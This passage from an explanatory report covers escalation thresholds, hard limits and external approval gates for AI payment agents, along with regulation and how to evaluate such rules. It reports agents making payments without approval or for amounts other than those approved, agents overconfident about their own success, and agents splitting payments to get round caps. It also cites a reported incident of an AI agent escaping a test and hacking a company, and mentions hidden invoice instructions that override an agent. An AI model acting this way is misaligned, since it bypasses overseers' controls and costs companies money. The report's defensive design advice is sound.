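| GPT-5-mini | 53% | €13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | €14 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | €32 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | €40 |
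| GPT-5-nano | 91% | €67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | €75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite value |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even with a hint that it could not be wrong. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

None of these thresholds suits the €2,000 invoice, which the agent should pay only if it is 99.7% sure. GPT-5-mini would pay it at a much lower confidence, which would be right if the company stood to lose only €13. The thresholds are only defaults, because the prompts didn't state any costs, but an instruction such as "escalate if unsure" doesn't state them either.

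To measure overconfidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate, and took that as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

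GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model responds to its own doubts as it would to a number in the prompt. Even so, a company should not assume that an agent that asks sensibly about one kind of payment will do the same for another.

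### Telling the model the costs

The researchers then told two of the models that a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, which means they should escalate below 75% accuracy. They also tried letting the models reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice when the prompt included the accuracy hint.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
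| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen predict more accurately but also escalate less, so it did not help. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight, although it only had to compare the accuracy in the prompt with 75%.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly 100% of the time in almost every test, including the film task, which was not in its training data. Its lowest score was 98.3%.

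When the researchers removed the accuracy hint, correct choices fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of four, where the decision depends most on the exact accuracy, they fell to between 48% and 68%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Fine-tuning had taught it a calculation that a line of code can do, but not how to estimate the accuracy. A company would do better to put the calculation in code and focus on the estimate.

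In a robotics experiment, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) told six open models the costs of a wrong repair and of asking a person. When the cost of asking quadrupled, the models asked about as often as before. In a related test, the models were given a list of answers that included being unable to determine the cause of a failure. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving that option from the end of the list to the start reduced its use from between 78% and 100% to at most 6%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs rather than the model's confidence.

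### Newer models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study dates from April 2026, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. The latest tests do not measure thresholds, but some cover related behaviour. In October 2026, Rupawalla gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon a set of tasks, nine of which required the agent to get a simulated manager's approval before moving money.

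The agents broke this requirement in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they made a payment. In 31 of these they paid without approval, in five they paid more than the approved amount, and in five they paid $20.47 too little. Gemini broke it in 17 of 64 attempts, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61, and Grok in none of 67. In one case, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800, even though the manager had authorised only $43,650. A good threshold for asking doesn't help if the agent pays before the answer arrives, so the payment system has to hold the payment until the reviewer responds.

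The models were also inconsistent. Sol fully completed 20 of the 25 single-assignment tasks at least once, but only eight of them in all eight attempts. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle the next invoice.

*DiscernBench* (November 2026) measures what happens when agents that used to decide requests themselves can escalate them to a higher reviewer. The results varied greatly by model. One model never escalated a decision it had previously made, while Qwen-2.5-32B escalated about half in one comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly escalated requests that it would otherwise have refused. In payments, escalating these is worth much less than escalating requests the agent would have approved, because a clerk saves €60 by overturning a wrong refusal and €2,000 by stopping a wrong release. A company should therefore count the two kinds of escalation separately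 when it tests an agent.

### An agent that investigates fraud

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested a language-model agent on cases that were difficult for a fraud classifier. The agent, based on the older Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts' other transfers, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". The 60 test cases came from simulated mobile payments, and half were fraudulent.

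The agent got 39 cases right, or 65%. Labeling every payment with a classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraudulent got 43 right, or 72%. The agent disagreed with the classifier eight times and was right twice. In all eight cases, it dismissed a fraud warning because the payment resembled a legitimate one in the reference data, and it explained its decision coherently whether it was right or wrong.

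The agent never chose to escalate. Sharma later added a rule that escalates a case when the agent contradicts a clear classifier score. The rule sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent had been wrong about both. But Sharma designed the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, so its success on them is no evidence that it would work on new ones.

This sample is too small to show much. The agent's true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 76%. Even if the agent and the classifier were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen about 29% of the time.

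The artificial mix of cases, 30 frauds and 30 legitimate payments, matters even more. The agent overrode the classifier to clear six frauds that the classifier correctly flagged and two legitimate payments that it wrongly flagged. In a similar group of difficult payments from the same data, only 0.18% were fraudulent. At that rate, the agent would correctly release about 185 legitimate payments for each additional fraud it let through. With B at €60 and L at €2,000, it would save about €11,100 for every €2,000 it lost, and so beat the classifier. This reversal rests on only two legitimate payments, so the study is not enough to determine whether the agent would save or lose money.

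### How small errors compound

Suppose the supplier-payment agent takes six steps: it reads the invoice, identifies the supplier, finds the purchase order, checks the delivery, checks the bank account and enters the payment. Each step has a 0.2% chance of a mistake that makes the payment wrong. If the agent compares each step with the 0.3% threshold for a €2,000 invoice, it never asks. But if the mistakes are independent, the chance that the payment is wrong is

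1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 1.2%

The expected loss is about €24, four times the cost of a review. With 20 such steps, the error probability would be 3.9% and the expected loss about €78.

Multiplying each step's chance of success to estimate the chance that all steps succeed is only safe if the mistakes are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If two steps both succeed when the coin lands heads, each has a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but they can never both succeed. The 50% estimate for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

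The chance that the invoice payment is wrong also depends on whether the six possible mistakes occur together. If a single misreading of the supplier's name causes all six, the payment is wrong only 0.2% of the time, and the agent should release it. If the mistakes never occur together, the figure is 1.2%. The company can't tell which is true from the six separate probabilities. It should measure how often finished payments are wrong and calibrate the agent's confidence against that rate, which also accounts for mistakes that a later step corrects.

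An agent's stated confidence may add little to predictions of whether it will succeed. Lin and colleagues recorded agents based on four models as they worked on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

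### Where to place the check

Having a clerk check all six steps would cost €36, more than the expected loss of €24. One €6 review just before the payment goes out covers the whole chain, if the clerk sees the original invoice and not only the agent's summary. An earlier check makes sense before any other step that is hard to undo. For example, if the agent can change a supplier's bank details in the company's records, a mistake there affects every later payment to that supplier.

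An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should stop. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to predict success before, during and after 100 programming tasks. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the actual rate was 35%. During the work, confidence fell in 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts, but by similar amounts whether they succeeded or failed. Predictions made before the work were slightly better at identifying which attempts would succeed, though the differences could be due to chance.

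Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01, but the AUC was 0.58, little better than guessing, so recalibration mostly moved the predictions towards the true average. Scores like these would show a payment agent's overall error rate but not which invoices to escalate. Alternatively, a second model can assess each action before the agent takes it. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) does this using feedback from past runs.

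Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the timing as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting costs something but brings more information. The study is about a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. Let a be the chance that the helper gets it right, w the cost of a wrong answer, c the cost of asking, k the cost of each further step and n the number of steps left. Asking now is cheaper than finishing alone when the chance of success is below

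a − c/w + nk/w

If the helper is right 90% of the time and asking costs 15% as much as a mistake, the threshold at the last step is 75%. With 39 steps left, each costing 0.2% as much as a mistake, the threshold is 82.8%.

This formula leaves out the option of asking later, when the model has more information. In a simulation where the small model had a 60% chance of success at the start, the formula handed over 62% of tasks after the first step. Shaikh's optimal rule accounts for the value of waiting. Its threshold started at 2%, rose to about 8%, and reached 75% at the very end. The optimal rule handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the simple formula handed over 68% in total and got 93.4% right.

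The rule depends on a good estimate of the chance of success. Shaikh proves that, at the simple formula's threshold, the extra cost from a bad estimate is at most w times the estimate's average error. In another simulation, 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail looked like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help less often because those tasks looked easy.

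Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 real programming tasks. The small model solved 62% alone. When it could hand over partway through, the pair solved about 75% while generating roughly the same amount of text as the small model alone. Handing over only after the small model had finished took 41% more text to reach that level. The test used a single fixed threshold, so it did not test the optimal rule. The stronger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, which resembles the problem of a clerk who struggles with the same invoices as the agent.

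For supplier payments, another look-up costs perhaps a few cents and a review costs €6, so the agent should usually gather the evidence first and ask just before it pays. A long queue is a reason to ask sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows how many failed searches an agent should tolerate before it asks a person, and that it can be worth searching further while waiting for an answer.

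The agent's note to the reviewer affects the cost of the review. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on simulated banking cases with a written policy, and found that 27% of its deferrals contained no information that would help a reviewer decide. The margin of error implies only about 11 deferrals, so the true share is very uncertain. If a vague note makes a clerk repeat the agent's search, and the review takes 15 minutes instead of 7.2, the review cost c rises from €6 to about €10.70. The lower threshold for a €2,000 invoice then rises from 0.3% to 0.53%. In a useful note for the invoice with the new bank account, the agent would say that the account differs from the one on file and that a call to the supplier's known number would settle the matter.

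## Limits that apply whatever the agent's confidence

The rules so far depend on q, the probability that a payment is wrong. A language-model agent may estimate q badly, and a fraudster may trick it into reporting a low value. Companies can therefore add hard limits, which force a review or a refusal regardless of q. For example, the agent might need a person's approval to pay more than €10,000 or to pay into a new account.

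### A cap and a threshold on the same two payments

Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve every payment above €10,000 and lets the agent release the rest. The agent has two payments to make. One is €12,000 to a supplier the company has paid for years, with a q of 0.01%. The other is €900 to a new payee, with a q of 2%.

The cap sends the €12,000 payment to the clerk, whose review costs €6, although the payment's expected loss is only €1.20. It releases the €900 payment, which has an expected loss of €18. A cost-based threshold would release the larger payment and send the smaller one to the clerk, because c/L is 0.05% for the larger payment and 0.67% for the smaller one. If the probabilities are right and the clerk makes no mistakes, the expected cost of the two decisions is €24 under the cap and €7.20 under the threshold.

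The waste grows with volume. If the company makes 300 payments a month like the €12,000 one, reviewing them all costs €1,800 and prevents €360 of expected losses. If the clerks instead reviewed 300 payments like the €900 one, they would prevent €5,400. Clerks who approve thousands of good payments in a row may also stop reading them.

The best argument for the cap is that the company can hardly know that q is 0.01%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 similar payments with no bad ones. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice might also get the agent to report 0.01% for a payment that is certainly bad. The cap wastes €4.80 on each honest €12,000 payment and saves about €12,000 on each such fraud, so it pays for itself if more than about one in 2,500 of these payments is a fraud that the agent misses.

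A cap is also easier to audit. An auditor needs only the payment log and the list of approvals, because any payment above €10,000 without an approval is a breach. Checking a threshold also requires each payment's score, the version of the model that produced it, evidence that the scores were calibrated, and the company's values for L, B and c.

A company can derive its cap from its record instead of picking a round number. If it has checked n similar payments and found none bad, the true error probability could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A review is worth €6 at that probability once the payment exceeds

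c / (3/n) = cn/3

With c at €6, the cap rises by €2 for each clean payment. A company with about 5,000 clean payments can therefore justify a €10,000 cap, and one with 10,000 can justify €20,000. But small payments are weak evidence about large ones, because a thief has more reason to fake a large invoice.

### New payees, changed details and irreversible actions

**New payees** need a limit because the agent has no payment history to judge them by. An account should count as new until a person has verified it, however many payments the agent has made to it. If one payment were enough to make an account familiar, a fraudster could send a €50 invoice first and a €9,000 invoice a month later. On cost alone, the first invoice would not be worth a review, since at a q of 2% its expected loss is €1.

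Since October 9, 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). A mismatch between the name and the account is a good reason to force a review, but a match doesn't rule out fraud, because a fraudster may have opened an account in a similar name. EU law also lets businesses opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, so a company should find out whether its agent's payments are checked.

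**Changes to bank details** can cost more than one payment. If the company pays a supplier €2,000 a month, and the supplier takes two months to complain that the money is missing, a fraudulent change costs €4,000. Suppose the change has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. A €6 glance by a clerk, which misses 40% of bad cases, then has an expected cost of €39.76, while a €25 phone call, which misses 5%, has an expected cost of €29.59. For a single €2,000 invoice with the same chance of fraud, the glance was cheaper. The clerk should call a number that was on file before the request arrived, because a fraudster may answer the number on the invoice.

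**Irreversible actions** leave no chance to correct a mistake. The company can cancel a transfer scheduled for tomorrow if someone notices the error in time, but it may never recover an instant payment. For payments, the cost formula already accounts for this through r, the share of the money the company gets back. The formula works less well for actions such as deleting payment records, giving another program access to the bank account or raising the agent's own cap. Nobody can credibly estimate L for these actions, and they are rare enough that asking a reviewer every time adds little work.

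### Payment splitting

A cap on single payments is easy to avoid by splitting a payment. Under a €10,000 cap, an €18,000 invoice can be settled in two payments of €9,000. A fraudster who knows the cap can send two invoices, and an agent told to get an invoice paid might split it to finish the task. Regulators already worry about AI systems that get around safeguards. A Reuters report carried by CNA cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

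Thresholds based on probability have the same weakness, as with the 200 invoices that named one new bank account. The agent escalates a €2,000 invoice with a q of 0.5% but releases ten €200 invoices with the same q, because each has an expected loss of only €1.

The agent should therefore apply both the cap and the threshold to the total the company is about to pay into the same account. If the invoices arrive one at a time, it can use the total over the past 30 days, including the new payment. In this example, it would ask a reviewer before the seventh payment, after the company had paid €1,200. With a limit on new payees, it would have asked before the first.

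The company also needs a limit on the agent's total payments across all accounts, since a fraudster can use many accounts. A daily limit restricts how much a faulty or manipulated agent can pay out before someone notices. A monthly limit is needed too, because an agent that loses €9,900 a day under a €10,000 daily limit loses €198,000 in 20 working days. The daily limit should cover the past 24 hours instead of the calendar day, or the agent could pay out the full amount just before midnight and again just after. Each payment should count toward the limit as soon as the agent submits it. Otherwise, 20 payments sent within a second might all pass before the running total changes.

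Legitimate payments will sometimes reach these totals. If the daily total is €50,000 and the company usually pays €80,000 at the end of the month, sending every payment above the total to review would give the clerk too many to check. A manager could instead review that day's list once and approve a higher total for the day.

Under EU law, a bank can skip its usual identity check on an online payment of up to €30, but only if the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

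No company or bank can see all the transaction splitting that affects it. In a response to a Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation, Stephen T points out that an agent's activity may look low-risk to each institution but be high-risk in aggregate. He argues that institutions should share information about frauds involving agents.

### Combining limits with thresholds

A simple way to combine a hard limit with the ordinary review band is to have the limit rule out releasing the payment without review. The agent then either escalates or blocks the payment, whichever costs less. For example, if the €12,000 payment were 95% likely to be bad, the agent should still block it without sending it to the clerk. When no limit applies, the agent uses the review band as usual.

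The table shows the cost of each rule for the €12,000 and €900 payments together, assuming a perfect clerk. The last column shows the cost if both payments are frauds and the agent has been tricked into scoring them at 0.01%.

| Rule | Expected cost if the scores are right | Cost if both are frauds scored at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | €24 | €906 |
| Threshold alone | €7.20 | €12,900 |
| Cap and threshold | €12 | €906 |
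| Cap, new-payee limit and threshold | €12 | €12 |

Adding the cap to the threshold costs €4.80 when the scores are right, which is little compared with the €12,000 loss it guards against. The new-payee limit adds no cost here because the threshold already sends the €900 payment to the clerk.

Hard limits cost more when reviewers are scarce, because they take up reviews that could save more money on other payments. If the clerk can review 50 payments a day and hard limits account for 20 of them, only 30 reviews are left for the rest. If limits take up most of the clerk's day, the company should raise the cap or hire another clerk. A payment that reaches a hard limit should wait for approval or fail, and should not go through because the clerk ran out of time, as happens when a hold expires in the simulation of Brazil's Pix system. Otherwise, a fraudster could defeat the limit by flooding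 the clerk with invoices.

### What financial authorities recommend

The FSB published its final guidance on AI in finance on October 15, 2026. According to CNA, it recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the level of oversight needed also depends on the agent's autonomy and complexity and on how well people can explain what it does.

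The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives more concrete examples. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it suggests requiring approval by one or two people above a certain value, which each firm sets. It also suggests keeping an audit trail and restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment. Finally, it suggests that firms investigate cases where reviewers consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. This addresses the main weakness of a low threshold, which sends reviewers so many good payments that they may approve them without checking.

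The draft allows for thresholds as well as caps. In one form of oversight it describes, people step in only when necessary, for instance when the AI's output has a low confidence score. A company that combines a cap with a review band would use both approaches. The sound practices are not binding, and the FSB did not intend them as an international standard.

In its final version, the FSB dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, and that new tools or prompts can change their actions and abilities, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). These changes in agents are a good reason for hard limits, because a €10,000 cap still works even if a new tool makes an agent's old calibration data worthless.

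The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) on July 3, 2026. SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution, so that no action goes ahead until the system has declared, authorised and assessed it. Fintech News Singapore reports that it applies to agents that act on their own, including those that start payments or approve credit. Financial institutions and fintech companies helped to develop it, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance will require.

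Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale. Firms that offer such agents must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation.

### The EU's fraud-rate schedule

EU law already combines caps with risk scores, though to decide when payers must pass an extra identity check rather than when a human must review a payment. It normally requires people paying online to prove who they are in two different ways, such as with a password and a phone (strong customer authentication). Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment firm skip this step for low-risk payments below a cap if its fraud rate is low enough.

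| Largest payment the firm can exempt | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can therefore exempt card payments of up to €250. No firm can exempt payments above €500, however low its fraud rate. A firm calculates its rate for each type of payment over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of that type. If the rate is too high for two quarters in a row, the firm loses the exemption for that size of payment. Each payment must also pass a real-time check for signs of risk such as unusual spending or malware.

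The schedule only loosely follows the cost-based threshold, c/L. Under that formula, doubling the amount would halve the acceptable risk, but going from €250 to €500 cuts the permitted card fraud rate to a sixth. The rates are also averages over all of a firm's payments, so they don't limit the risk of any single payment.

A company could also tie its agent's cap to the agent's record. If each clean payment added €2 to the cap, the agent could start at €5,000 after 2,500 clean payments and rise to €10,000 after 5,000, and the company could lower the cap again if frauds appeared. The EU schedule may not apply to the company's payments, because EU law has a separate exemption for businesses that pay through secure corporate systems.

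The EU's Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The Council of the EU adopted its position on October 29, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the text by 45 votes to two, and that the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. If publication follows in early 2027, the main fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, and the name check will cover all credit transfers about six months later.

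The regulation will require banks to refund consumers in full when a fraudster impersonates the consumer's bank, provided the consumer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. This would not help the company with the €2,000 invoice, because the company is not a consumer and the fraudster impersonated a supplier, so L stays at €2,000. Payment providers will also have to offer spending limits and blocking features, according to PYMNTS. Consumers who let an agent shop for them could then have a spending cap that the bank enforces.

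The agreed text also makes companies that supply authentication technology liable if they fail to support strong customer authentication, but only for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. The high-risk list includes judging whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the list either, so the Act doesn't require the agent in the running example to ask a clerk about anything. A bank that used the same fraud score to decide whether to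 lend to someone could not rely on the exception.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest. The date matters to lenders but not to a company whose agent only pays suppliers.

### Keeping the check outside the agent

A limit written into the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than €10,000 without approval", can fail. A language model can misinterpret an instruction or fail to follow it, and a fraudster's hidden text may override it. In Rupawalla's tests, agents that needed a manager's approval sometimes paid without it.

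It is safer for a separate program between the agent and the bank to enforce the limits. The agent can only propose a payment, and the program holds the password or key that releases money. It checks each proposal against the limits, then sends it to the bank, refuses it or passes it to a clerk for review. The program needs no language model, so it won't follow instructions hidden in an invoice, and its rules are simple enough to test thoroughly.

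The gate has to use its own records, because otherwise a manipulated agent can get past the new-payee limit by reporting that a supplier is familiar. The gate should check the account against a list of verified accounts that the agent can't edit, and add up the totals itself. The agent must also have no other route to the bank. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, similarly includes defining an agent's limits and permissions as a way to contain risk by design.

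An approval should cover one exact payment. Suppose a clerk approves "the invoice from the supplier" for €2,000, and the agent then pays €2,400, pays a different account or pays twice. The clerk approved the invoice but none of these payments. Some of Rupawalla's agents paid a different amount from the one approved, so this can happen without fraud.

To prevent an approval from being used twice or for a different payment, the gate that releases the money can record the account number, amount, currency and invoice number that the clerk saw, along with an expiry time. It adds a digital signature, a code computed from these details with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Before releasing the money, the gate checks that the payment matches the signed details exactly and that the approval hasn't been used before. If any detail has changed, the agent has to ask for approval again. The approval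 should name the account number as well as the supplier, because someone could change the supplier's bank details between approval and payment.

EU law applies the same principle to customers who approve online payments. Under the 2018 regulation, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

Binding an approval to a specific payment doesn't stop a clerk from approving the wrong one. If the clerk sees only the agent's summary, a manipulated agent can describe a fraudster's account as the supplier's usual one, and the gate will release the payment once the clerk approves it. The gate should therefore show the clerk the original invoice and the supplier's account number from the company's own records, and mark any difference between them.

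## Testing an escalation rule before and after launch

To estimate what an agent's thresholds and limits would save before it handles real money, a company can replay last year's payments through the new rule, look up how each one turned out, and add up the costs. Its records, however, show outcomes only for payments it actually made.

### Why replaying past payments misleads

If the old rule blocked an invoice, the company may never have learned whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose the new rule would release 50 invoices of €2,000 each that the old rule blocked. This would save €3,000 if all 50 were legitimate and lose €100,000 if all were fraudulent. The company can't find out how many were fraudulent by replaying past invoices through the new rule.

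If the company counts every blocked payment as fraud, the old rule will seem never to have blocked an honest supplier. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) warns that models retrained on such labels learn from earlier models' false alarms, which can undo attempts to make them fairer. If the company leaves out the blocked payments instead, the remaining data will contain little of the fraud that the old rule caught. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse in validation when retrained a year later. Manapat attributes this more to the earlier model's blocking than to any change in fraudsters' methods.

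Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here too, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). They can fail even if the data include everything that influenced past decisions. For example, if the old rule blocked every invoice from one country, the company has no outcomes from that country to give extra weight to.

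The old rule also determined which payments the clerks saw. If it escalated only payments above €10,000, the company doesn't know how well its clerks judge a €900 payment to a new payee. It can't treat their verdicts as the truth either, because a clerk who misses 40% of bad payments has recorded those payments as good. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires correct answers that are independent of the reviewers.

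Outcomes also arrive late. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of a fraud model at the payments firm Ant International, measured this delay for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reported by late October, about 66% was reported within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. A company that evaluates its rule after one month will miss about a third of the fraud. A replay should also hide any outcome that arrived after the date of the decision, because that information would not have been available at the time.

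### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new rule scores live payments and records what it would do, while the old rule still makes the decisions. This shows how many cases a day would reach the clerks and whether the software works, without risking any money. But as in a replay, payments that the old rule blocks still have no outcome.

Ant International avoided this gap in a test on payments for small and medium-sized businesses. For eight weeks, three fraud models scored payments without intervening. The firm then measured how much of the fraud fell within each model's highest-scoring 0.5% of payments. The share was 29.8% for the new model and 7.4% for the older tree-based model.

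From August 3 to October 14, each model made real decisions on a random share of payments and could intervene on 0.5% of them. The new model's rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 28% lower by value than the older model's. This is consistent with the shadow run, where catching four times as much fraud reduced the share missed only from about 93% to 70%, or by roughly a quarter.

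### Releasing a few would-be blocks

A company can learn about blocked payments by releasing a small random share of them and seeing what happens. As Manapat describes Stripe's method, Stripe assigns each payment a chance of release and records it. Stripe then weights each released payment by 1 divided by that chance, so that it also represents similar payments that stayed blocked.

Suppose an agent would block 300 payments of €50. The company releases a random 20% of those that score from 90% to 95%, and a random 5% of those that score higher.

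| Score | Would-be blocks | Released | Good | Bad | Weight | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 100 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Above 95% | 200 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 180 |

The company estimates that 40 of the 300 payments, or 13%, are good. Without weights, it would have calculated 5 out of 30, or 17%, because it released more of the doubtful payments.

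The company can test other rules on the same weighted records. For payments that score from 90% to 95%, blocking costs an average of €12, because an estimated 20% are good and each wrong block costs €60. A review by a clerk who makes no mistakes costs €6, so escalating all 100 of these payments would save €600. But the 20% estimate comes from only 20 payments, four of which were good, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A review is worthwhile only if that share is above 10%.

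The 25 bad payments cost the company €1,250, while releasing the five good ones saved €300. If the payments had been €2,000 each, the bad ones would have cost €50,000, so the company should release only low-value payments in the experiment. For a random share of the larger payments it would otherwise block, it can phone the supplier at €25 a call, although this check misses some fraud. The experiment should exclude payments that a hard limit stops.

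Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the blocking cutoff, where the company is least certain, and very few of those that are almost certainly fraud. But if the company releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Even in the small example above, the one good payment that scored above 95% accounts for half of the estimated wrong blocks.

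The weighting also assumes that payments are independent, but they aren't when a thief retries a declined card ten times. Manapat solves this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session. For invoices, the company could make one random choice for each bank account and cap its total losses on that account.

Some firms may be unable to release any payments they suspect are fraudulent. If they assign cases to clerks at random, they can use the differences between strict and lenient clerks, because the lenient ones approve some payments that the strict ones would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach, which earlier researchers used to study judges' bail decisions.

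*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tests a language-model agent on payment data from a production system. The agent rates risk from 1 to 5 and blocks payments rated 4 or 5. To estimate whether some payments rated 4 would be safe to release, Tan and colleagues look instead at what happened to similar payments rated 3. This causes no extra fraud, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

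### Random reviews of would-be releases

A company also needs to check payments that the agent would release, because a supplier who gets €200 too much may not mention it. Sending a random share of these payments to a clerk can find such errors, and it shows how clerks judge cases that the old rule never sent them. The clerk shouldn't know which cases were chosen at random.

If the agent would release 9,500 payments a month, reviewing 1% of them, or 95 payments, costs €570. With an error rate of 0.2%, that sample would include a bad payment only about once every five months. The company will learn more by reviewing, say, 10% of payments just below the escalation threshold and 0.5% of the rest, then weighting the results by 10 and 200 respectively to correct for the different sampling rates.

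*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that investigating only the most suspicious insurance claims can prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to how likely each one seems to be fraudulent. This still catches more fraud than choosing claims with equal probability.

### What to report

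Suppose a company randomly divides 20,000 invoices of €2,000 each between two rules, with 9,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign invoices in each group. The table shows made-up results after every outcome is known.

| Measure | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98% | 94% |
| Cost of reviews | €1,200 | €3,600 |
| Bad payments released by the agent | 12 of 9,750 (0.12%) | 6 of 9,370 (0.06%) |
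| Bad payments approved by clerks | 2 | 4 |
| Value lost | €28,000 | €20,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 24 (€1,440) | 22 (€1,320) |
| Total cost | €30,640 | €24,920 |
| Domestic invoices wrongly blocked | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Foreign invoices wrongly blocked | 0.5% | 1.2% |

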